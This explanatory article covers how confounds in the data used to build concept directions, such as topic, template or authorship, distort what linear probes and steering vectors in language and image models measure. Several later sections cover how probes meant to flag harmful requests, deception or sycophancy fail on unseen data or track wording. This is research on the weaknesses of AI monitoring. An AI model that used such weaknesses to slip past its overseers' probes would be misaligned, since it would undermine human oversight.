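# How the data used to build a concept direction shapes what a probe measures

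## What a concept direction is and how one is built

A concept direction is a direction in the space of numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Researchers take it to represent one concept, such as truth, deception or fear. They compute it from two sets of example texts, one with the concept and one without it. They can then use the direction to measure how strongly the concept is present in a new text, or to push the model's output towards or away from the concept. The approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that language models encode high-level concepts as directions. A few dozen examples are often enough to build a direction, and the method appeals to people who want to check a model for dishonesty without relying on the model's own answers.

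But two sets of texts almost never differ in only one way. If the honest examples are also shorter, more formal or from a different website, the same computation captures length, formality or origin along with honesty. A direction can therefore score well on the examples used to build it and still measure something other than the concept it is named after.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

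"The city of Chicago is in Canada" is one of the false statements that Marks and Tegmark (2023) used to search for a truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth*. A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the seven words and the full stop is one token, there are eight. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the list already there. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given position after a given layer is an activation. In Llama-3-8B, the eight tokens give 256 activations, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

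The choice among the 256 matters because an activation can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. At "Chicago" the model has not yet processed "Canada", so nothing there can encode that the statement is false. To find the right place, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B label the statement as true or false, ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time. The copies shifted the answer towards "true" in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For their truth direction in this model, they used the layer 15 activation at the statement's full stop.

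### Scoring an activation

A linear probe is a classifier that reduces an activation $h$ to one number, its dot product with a direction $\theta$:

$$s = h \cdot \theta = h_1\theta_1 + h_2\theta_2 + \dots + h_d\theta_d$$

If activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (1, 0, 2) would give a score of (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (0.5 × 2) = 3. The further the activation lies along the direction, the higher the score. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

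AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.8 and −0.5. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (all but 0.3 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the direction would give 1/6, and a value that low means the probe separates the two classes but in the wrong order. Adding 10 to all five scores would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but a probe with its threshold at zero would then classify every statement as true.

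### Four ways to compute the direction

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The resulting direction points from the average of one set of points to the average of the other. Every feature whose average differs between the sets contributes to it in proportion to that difference.

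Logistic regression ignores the centres and searches for the weights that classify the examples best. With labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1, and leaving out a constant term, it solves

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot h_i}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the weights small. This can separate classes whose means are a poor guide, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Marks and Tegmark describe what it can cost. Suppose the activations also encode some feature unrelated to truth, along a line that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature to get a cleaner boundary, and they no longer point along truth. The difference of means averages the feature out, provided that it varies independently of the label.

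Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference of means and corrects it for the spread within each class:

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean. The correction gives less weight to coordinates that vary more within a class. For example, if the means differ by (1, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within a class but the second has four times the variance of the first, the corrected direction is proportional to (1, 0.25).

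The last estimator works on pairs. *Representation Engineering* (2023) takes matched positive and negative activations, subtracts one from the other, flips the sign of every second difference, and keeps the first principal component, the line along which the differences spread most:

$$d_i = (-1)^i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\right)^2$$

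Without the flipping, principal component analysis would delete what all the pairs share, because it first subtracts the average $\bar d$. The method works best when the two members of a pair differ only in the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models, using randomly formed pairs. The method's average AUROC was only 0.712, compared with 0.942 for the difference of means and 0.940 for a logistic probe.

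Probes with similar accuracy can have very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether it would obey the developer's instruction or the user's when the two conflicted. At its best layer, the difference of means was right 81% of the time on balanced data, logistic regression 92% and discriminant analysis 97%. They then compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average absolute cosine was 0.30 between logistic regression and discriminant analysis, 0.07 between logistic regression and the difference of means, and 0.02 between the difference of means and discriminant analysis. Two random directions in that space would average about 0.01. All three directions helped predict the outcome, so the accuracy figures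 give no reason to call any one of them "the" direction for the concept.

### Where unwanted differences come from

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives a small example of how one word pair can fit several contrasts. "King" and "queen" fit the contrast between male and female, but they fit equally well the contrast between words starting with k and words starting with q, or between one playing card and the next. Adding "uncle" and "aunt" would rule out the letters and the cards, but someone has to think of those alternatives first.

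The construction data are the labeled examples used to compute a concept direction. A confound is a feature other than the concept that correlates with the label in those data. The part of the direction that comes from the confound is called the spurious component; the next section gives the algebra. Building a direction involves at least seven ordinary decisions that can introduce confounds.

- Positive examples can share a topic, a length or a vocabulary. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues drew the positive examples of each concept from one fitting genre (prose, code or mathematics) and the negative ones from all three. A direction for some programming concept can then be partly a direction for code. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 on this benchmark, not far below the best probes.

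- The choice of negative examples settles what the subtraction cancels. Someone who wants a direction for the loop keyword "for" could contrast loops with ordinary code, but then the mere presence of the word separates the sets. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) therefore adds a set in which the same word occurs in a comment, a string or a name, with matched surroundings, so that only its role differs.

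- A prompt template, the fixed wording around each example, leaves a strong mark of its own. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as normal use, and put identical tasks inside every combination. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Across different pairs it was 0.37. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) warns that even a nearly meaningless mismatch near the start of a prompt can swamp the difference of interest, and advises a shared opening of several tokens.

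- Authorship is easy to overlook, because many builders have a language model write their examples. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found that human and machine-written Wikipedia text separate cleanly in Llama-3-8B from about layer 6, and that probes need fewer than 100 examples to come near their best performance. If people wrote one class and a model the other, the direction will very probably contain the difference. Two models can cause the same trouble. In AxBench's training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones.

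- The token position decides which words lie closest to the reading. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so that statements ending in "China" sat together whether true or false. Averaging over all positions avoids this but lets in the template, since its words count towards the average too.

- Early layers stay close to individual words, and a direction from them leans on vocabulary. Late layers can hold information that no longer does anything. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects: a probe could read the count from the object positions in the final layer, yet replacing those activations left the model's answer unchanged. Trying every layer and keeping the best score also keeps some luck.

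- Each estimator has its own weakness for confounds. The difference of means keeps any average difference, however irrelevant. Discriminant analysis magnifies small differences that are very consistent, such as a formatting mark on every positive example, and logistic regression can rely on them too. The paired method keeps whatever varies most between the members of a pair. Estimators also differ in how much they depend on the particular sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed directions from two halves of the same English data, and in one model the halves agreed at 0.86 for the difference of means but at 0.52 for the weights of a logistic probe. That ranking might change with another layer or a different penalty on the weights.

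### Four questions behind one score

An AUROC of 0.95 leaves at least four questions open about a probe: whether the label can be read from the activations, whether the probe detects the concept itself, whether the direction works on other material, and whether the model uses the direction. The answers can differ within a single study. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) built probes in six open models, before and after their training as assistants, to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The paper reports a sensitivity index, d′, which converts to AUROC as $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

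The probes detected authorship in texts held out from training, with a median AUROC of about 0.83 on chat messages cut to 25 words and about 0.97 on newspaper articles. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, AUROC fell to 0.50, so the probes had not merely memorised their examples.

It is less clear what the probes detect. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached about 0.89 on the chats, more than the typical probe. The probes may still have detected authorship, since authorship may largely consist of habits of wording, but their success is not evidence that they detected anything deeper than wording. It is therefore often better to compare a probe with a baseline that doesn't use activations than with chance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict 80% of outcomes from only the type of conflict in the prompt, the style of each instruction and which side gave which instruction.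 Discriminant analysis improved on that baseline by 17 points, and the difference of means by only one. A further check is to change the input so that the concept changes, then apply the same probe without retraining. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reserves the term "strong decodability" for probes that pass this check.

Laubrock's newspaper probes failed when applied unchanged to the chats. Those from the Gemma models had a median AUROC of about 0.37, so features that marked AI writing in the news marked human writing in the chats. Probes built on the chats still ranked AI writing above human writing in the news, but weakly, with AUROCs of roughly 0.60 to 0.73. By contrast, Quaremba and colleagues found authorship directions that were closely aligned across datasets and beat other detectors on unfamiliar text. Their training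 sets mixed several sources of variation, such as different generators within one domain, whereas Laubrock's newspaper corpus held 103 segments from 14 articles. This difference in breadth may explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this on the two collections together.

The models' own answers also did not follow the information that probes could read. When asked directly who had written each chat message, the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B ranked the texts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.22 to 0.28 depending on the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that later layers may never use what a probe can decode. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene by adding the direction to the activations or deleting it, as a later section discusses. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of such an intervention. Marks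 and Tegmark built truth directions from statements about cities and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged false Spanish translations. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true translations. The logistic regression direction moved them 13% of the way, although it classified the translations about equally well.

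## Directions built with a known confound in the data

Nobody has a full list of the confounds in ordinary data, so we can't say how much of a direction comes from the concept. Researchers therefore add a known confound to the data, or deliberately build a direction from confounds, and measure what happens. The simplest case has only two numbers per activation and doesn't need a model.

### A direction with two coordinates

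Suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept (+1 for positive examples, −1 for negative ones) and the second encodes the topic (5 for topic A, 0 for topic B), each with random noise of variance 1. The ideal concept direction is (1, 0), but in the construction data, 90% of the positives and only 50% of the negatives come from topic A.

The average positive activation is then (1, 4.5) and the average negative one is (−1, 2.5), so the difference of means is (2, 2), which gives topic as much weight as the concept. A typical negative from topic A, at (−1, 5), scores 8, while a typical positive from topic B, at (1, 0), scores 2.

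The same calculation works for any confound that simply adds something to the activation. Write $h = y\,a + z\,b + \text{noise}$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 for the concept, $z$ is 1 with the confound and 0 without it, and $a$ and $b$ are the vectors that they contribute. If a share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the negatives have the confound, the difference of means is on average

$$\theta = 2a + (p - q)\,b$$

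The term $(p-q)\,b$ is the spurious component, which is zero when the shares $p$ and $q$ are equal, however large $b$ is. Here $b$ is (0, 5) and $p - q$ is 0.4, so the spurious component is (0, 2). It grows with the imbalance in the data and with how strongly the model encodes the confound. For example, a model may well encode topic far more strongly than honesty, in which case even a small imbalance can make the direction reflect topic more than honesty.

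Linear discriminant analysis does better on the same data because it divides each coordinate by its variance within the classes. The concept coordinate has a variance of 1. The topic coordinate's variance includes both the noise and the spread between the two topics, so it is 1 + 25 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.25 for the positives and 1 + 25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.25 for the negatives, or 5.25 on average. The direction is therefore (2, 2/5.25), or about (2, 0.38). The negative from topic A now scores about −0.1 and the positive from topic B still scores 2, so they are ranked correctly.

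With the noise included, the three directions have these AUROCs on new examples:

| Direction | Same topic mix as the construction data | Half of each class from topic A | All positives from B, all negatives from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means, (2, 2) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Discriminant analysis, (2, 0.38) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The difference of means scores fairly well on test data with the same skew, but it is almost always wrong when the skew reverses. A similar change between two collections might explain inverted scores like those of Laubrock's newspaper probes on chat messages. Discriminant analysis even beats the ideal direction on data with the same mix as its training set, because the topic helps to predict the label there. Directions that keep some of the confound therefore score better on held-out examples from the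 same source.

Logistic regression can give weight to a confound even when the confound doesn't predict the label. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the topic, with two positives at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two negatives at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Each class has one example of each topic, so the difference of means is (4, 0), which has no topic component. A max-margin classifier maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. With the direction (1, 0), that distance is 1. With (1, 1), all four examples are about 1.41 from the boundary, so the max-margin direction is (1, 1), which gives topic as much weight as the concept.

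This happens because topic is correlated with the label among the examples nearest to the boundary. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved more generally, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, that a max-margin probe gives some weight to any other features that separate those nearest examples, even if the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights converges to the same solution when the classes are separable, and they nearly always are with thousands of coordinates and a hundred examples. Balancing the counts therefore protects the difference of means, but not necessarily a trained classifier.

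### When topic and label coincide

If all positives instead come from topic A and all negatives from topic B, the class averages are (1, 5) and (−1, 0), and the difference of means is (2, 5). Discriminant analysis can correct for topic only when topic varies within a class. Here it doesn't, so both coordinates have a within-class variance of 1, and discriminant analysis also gives (2, 5).

Someone who wanted a direction for topic A would collect the same examples and attach the same labels, so no estimator can determine from those data alone which of the two directions is wanted. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that more than one answer fits the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't settle which is right. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that separating the two concepts requires either an extra assumption or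 at least a couple of examples in which one is present without the other.

Mueller and colleagues tested how much correlation between concepts logistic probes can tolerate. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, each with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They oversampled sentences that were both positive and about science, and trained the probes on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes' outputs tracked the true labels about equally well until the correlation between the paired concepts reached 0.5, and got worse beyond that. The 90/50 mix above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, which the logistic probes tolerated, although it is enough to ruin the difference of means. The tolerance might be lower with less data, because a correlation of 0.9 leaves thousands of counterexamples in several hundred thousand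 sentences but perhaps only one or two in a set of fifty.

Another method in the study, a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of inputs, held steady even at a correlation of 1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. The method's theory assumes that only some of the concepts change between the two inputs in a pair, and non-identifiability makes an extra assumption of this sort necessary. Ordinary probes still gave better results up to a correlation of 0.9.

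In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a perfect confound into training data for image classifiers. They drew three sets of synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. They trained a separate network on each set and computed directions for all the concepts. The directions for red and triangle had no positive association in the first network and a slight one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as repeated estimates of a single concept's direction are.

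Even the slight association produced a misleading result on TCAV, a standard test of whether a concept influences a classifier. TCAV measures how often a small step along the concept's direction raises the output for a class. In the second network, red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly whatever their colour, so it probably did not use red. But the network in these experiments was also trained on the skewed images, so the association may be in how it encodes red and not only in the examples used to build the direction, and balancing those examples would not necessarily remove it.

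### A planted topic in a language model

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately skewed the topics in the construction data for ten AxBench concepts. They grouped the instructions into five topics by their activations, then made two equal-sized sets for each concept, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

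Their basic direction is similar to a difference of means, but runs from the average of all the concept classes to the average of the target class. With the skewed data, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. The researchers rescale every direction to length 1 before adding it to the activations, so by Pythagoras the part unrelated to the topic direction, which includes any separate contribution from the concept, has a length of only 0.53. Adding the direction therefore changes the activations mostly along the topic direction.

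The steered text got worse accordingly. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three ratings gave the score. It fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skew, a loss of 46%. As a reference, Xenos and colleagues used the true topic labels to compute the unit topic direction $u$ and deleted it from the skewed direction:

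$$\delta' = \delta - u\,(u \cdot \delta)$$

This "oracle" scored 0.583. It recovered the whole loss, so the topic direction was very probably the main cause of that loss. It also did slightly better than the direction from the natural mix, perhaps because the natural mix wasn't balanced either and its direction also contained some topic. However, the skew was extreme, and the experiment measured steering rather than classification, so it gives no AUROC for a probe with a cosine of 0.849 to its confound.

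### Removing the topic without topic labels

Using the oracle requires knowing what the confound is. Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering, which instead requires labelled examples of other concepts. It works in five steps.

1. Average the activations of each concept class, and average those averages to get a common centre $\mu_G$. The displacement of the target class is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$.
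2. For every class, compute the scatter around the common centre, $S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$, where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within the class. The scatter along a line is large if the members of the class differ along that line, or if the class as a whole lies far from the centre along it.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target, with a weight $r$, to get $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}}$.
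4. Take the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. These are the lines along which the scatter of the target class most exceeds that of the others.
5. Project $\delta_t$ onto those lines and discard the rest.

The two-coordinate example shows what this does. Treat the positives as the target and the negatives as the only other class, with $r = 1$ and $k = 1$. The centre is (0, 3.5), and the two classes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from it. These displacements contribute equally to both scatters and cancel, which leaves only the difference in covariance:

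$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3.25 - 7.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is (1, 0). Projecting (1, 1) onto it gives (1, 0), the ideal direction, and nobody had to label a topic.

The method worked here because topic varied more among the negatives than among the positives. If half of the positives and 90% of the negatives came from topic A, the −4 would become +4, and the method would keep the topic and discard the concept. If topic and label coincided, $A_t$ would be zero and the method would have no basis for choosing one line over another. The method therefore needs other classes, preferably several that vary in whatever the target class has in common.

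In the planted experiment, the projected direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, 88% of what the method reached with the natural mix. In a separate test on 20 concepts, Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts from 0 to 50. With none, the method had only a general set of negative examples. Adding five to ten brought most of the gain, and the score peaked at 20 and declined at 50. The decline may occur because a large pool begins to include concepts closely related to the target, whose scatter cancels part of the target concept.

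The method also has two settings, $k$ and $r$, which the researchers tuned for each concept using the score of the steered text. Using the same settings for all concepts lowered the AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19 points, though the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. Someone who wants to measure deception, rather than make a model use fishing vocabulary, may have no comparable score to tune on.

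### What deletion can take with it

Deleting a known confound direction requires estimating that direction from data too. In the two-coordinate example, topic A contains more positives, so its average minus topic B's is (0.95, 5) instead of (0, 5). Deleting this direction from (2, 2) leaves (1.56, −0.30), which is far better than (2, 2) but has lost about a fifth of the concept and leans slightly towards topic B. If topic and label coincide, the concept and confound directions are identical and the deletion leaves nothing.

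Kumar and colleagues proved a similar result for a method that trains a probe for an unwanted feature, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. Under their assumptions, the first deletion damages the features the user wanted to keep, and later deletions can't restore them. In their experiments on text, the damage grew with the correlation between the wanted and unwanted features, until the classifier did no better than chance.

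The same difficulty arises in *MANCE* (2026), a study of methods for erasing one attribute from activations while leaving others intact. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the absolute correlation between "male" and "wearing lipstick" is about 0.78. Each attribute partly predicts the other, so it is hard to erase one and keep the other. The study reports separate results for the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated, since preserving unrelated attributes is a weak test of an erasure method.

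*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead splits a finished difference-of-means direction into parts with more consistent meanings. A direction for unsafe content contained directions for refusal, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Researchers still have to decide which parts belong to the concept, and refusal could count as part of "unsafe" in a model that has learned to refuse. A later section covers work that subtracts the components shared by several emotion directions.

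### Directions trained on a probe's mistakes

A confound can strongly affect a probe even if nobody planted it in the data. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, they trained an ordinary logistic probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on more images without the object until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing it. They trained a second probe with these false positives as the positive class, so its training data included no images of the object it was supposed to detect.

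On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the false-positive probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for sink and toilet, which are found in the same room.

This makes accuracy weak evidence that a probe measures its concept, but it doesn't show that most of an ordinary probe is spurious. The two directions would resemble each other somewhat anyway, because the first probe chose the images used to train the second. Some false positives may also share real features with the object. A van that a car probe accepts has wheels and windows, and a direction trained on vans would find cars partly by those features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also subtracted the false-positive direction from the ordinary one, using the same formula as the oracle above.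 Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in images generated to match the resulting car direction. They call the approach promising, but note that adding the false positives to the training set as negatives might work better.

They propose three kinds of measure to go with accuracy. Hard accuracy is the accuracy after the background of each test image has been swapped for a random one without the object. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the object that comes from inside its outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the score moves when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background:

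$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the activation of image $i$. A value of 1 means the change is perpendicular to the direction. The table gives hard accuracy and the segmentation score for three kinds of direction, including one trained to match the outlines of the objects.

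| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Hard accuracy gives the clearest evidence of the three measures, because its test images break the link between object and background. The two common kinds of direction did little better than guessing when objects lacked their usual backgrounds. Some of the drop may come from the odd look of the pasted images, but the direction trained on outlines lost only four points on the same images. The segmentation score is harder to interpret, since an activation at one place in a network like this also depends on the surrounding pixels. Robustness is the weakest measure. All the directions scored above 0.9, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with thousands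 of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

### An age direction that changed gender

Steering can make a confound visible. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, edit generated images by adding a direction to the encoded text prompt. They build the direction from pairs of prompts written by a language model. One set of prompts for age contained pairs like "young woman" and "old man", and most of the old people in it were men. Steering with the resulting direction made a person look older but also more masculine.

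Their fix has two parts. They ask the language model for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and they average the activations only over the words that express the concept, here "young" and "old". With both changes, editing a face's age changed its gender less. They show this in a single set of pictures and did not measure gender or test each part separately, so the evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence that the fix works. The word "person" may also not be neutral for the model. If a text encoder associates "old person" with men, even perfectly balanced prompts will produce a direction with some gender in it.

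### More examples do not remove a confound

Adding examples reduces the error in a direction that comes from having too few of them, but not the error that comes from skewed data. In the two-coordinate example with $n$ examples per class, the topic part of the difference of means should be 0, but it is 2 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10.5/n}$. It typically lies between about 1 and 3 with 10 examples per class, and between 1.9 and 2.1 with 1,000. From four examples per class onwards, the confound contributes more to the expected squared error than chance does.

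Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the part that does shrink. Their setting is common in work on images, where a few dozen examples of the concept stay fixed and a researcher draws $N$ random examples for the other class. Under mild conditions, they proved that the logistic regression direction $\beta_N$ approaches a fixed limit $\beta_\infty$:

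$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the direction falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth. The same rate provably holds for the difference of means. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the rate held approximately for images, tables, text and combined image-text models.

The theorem does not guarantee that $\beta_\infty$ is the direction of the concept. The limit depends on the fixed positive examples and the source of the random ones, including every systematic difference between them. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the choice of dataset as a separate problem, and cite earlier work in which directions for the same concept from different datasets had low cosine similarity. They recommend the difference of means for finding a stable direction, because it gave the least variation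 for a given amount of computing. This is good advice for reducing noise, but with confounded data the difference of means converges quickly to the wrong direction.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the construction data from 10 to 250 images per class, and the accuracy of the logistic and outline-trained directions rose steadily. The difference-of-means direction was already accurate with few images and hardly improved with more. If 99 of 100 positives share a background, the one exception barely changes their average, but a classifier can shift its boundary to classify it correctly. More data can therefore help a classifier rely less on a confound, but only if the new examples include exceptions to it.

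Two halves of a dataset share the same confounds, so agreement between directions built from each half can't show whether those directions are confounded. Noël's directions for test-like prompts, for instance, agreed almost perfectly across halves but poorly across different wordings. Changing the mix of examples reduces a confound's effect far more than adding examples in the same mix. In the two-coordinate example, 100 examples per class, with half of each class from topic A, give a topic part of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38, whereas a million skewed examples give 2. Crossed designs change the mix in this way for prompts about evaluation by combining every value of the concept with every value of the suspected confound.

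## Harmful-request probes compared with word counts

AI companies use probes to flag harmful requests because a probe reuses activations the model already computes and adds almost no computation of its own. Researchers who build these probes often take the harmful prompts from one published collection and the harmless prompts from another, so every difference between the collections is also a difference between the harmful and harmless prompts.

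Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what such probes measure. They trained a support vector machine to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless prompts, using the model's last-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was above 98% in every case.

### Unseen collections

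For a transfer test, the researchers trained probes on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three collections not used in training. They did this for seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 14 probes. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of four probes classified correctly. The Qwen probe did best of all 14 on both harmful test collections.

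| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Each unseen collection contains only one class, so these figures depend heavily on the threshold. A uniform drop in all scores could make a probe miss nearly every harmful prompt without lowering its AUROC. Such a drop can't fully explain the results, though, because nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. A probe that ranks prompts well should not do that at any threshold. The Gemma probe in the table flagged 10.2% of Dolly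 and nothing in HarmBench, so its AUROC between those two collections is at most 0.898 and may be much lower.

One possible reason is grammatical. Alpaca consists largely of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions largely of questions, but the harmful requests in AdvBench are also instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would therefore classify them as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. It is probably only part of the answer, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes classified most of them as harmless.

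The failure did not depend much on how the probe was built. Probes using first-layer activations were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets and 23% to 33% accurate on AdvBench. Models with and without assistant training gave similar results.

### What a word count can show

If the words alone give the label away, a classifier without activations should do well too. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words and of sequences of two or three words. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word or sequence $w$ in a prompt $x$, where $n_w(x)$ is the number of times it occurs:

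$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose "illegally" is 40 times as common in the harmful prompts as in the harmless ones, and "recipe" is ten times as common in the harmless ones. If the classes are equally large, a word-count classifier gives a prompt that contains each word once, and otherwise only neutral words, odds of 40/10, or four to one, of being harmful. The actual word-count classifiers reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00 on the collections that the probes had separated almost perfectly, and most exceeded 0.95.

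Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns. The evidence for that is weak, because a person who judged the same prompts by their meaning would also score close to 100%. The comparison does show that surface cues alone are enough for high scores, as it did for Laubrock's authorship probes.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that its accuracy exceeds that of the strongest baseline without activations. By that standard, many probes provide little evidence. For probes that detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports text-only AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 for answers from Gemma-3-12B, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 0.84 and 0.88,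 which is 0.03 to 0.08 below. Even a clear margin over a word-count baseline wouldn't show why the probe does better, since it might be using word order or formatting that word counts miss.

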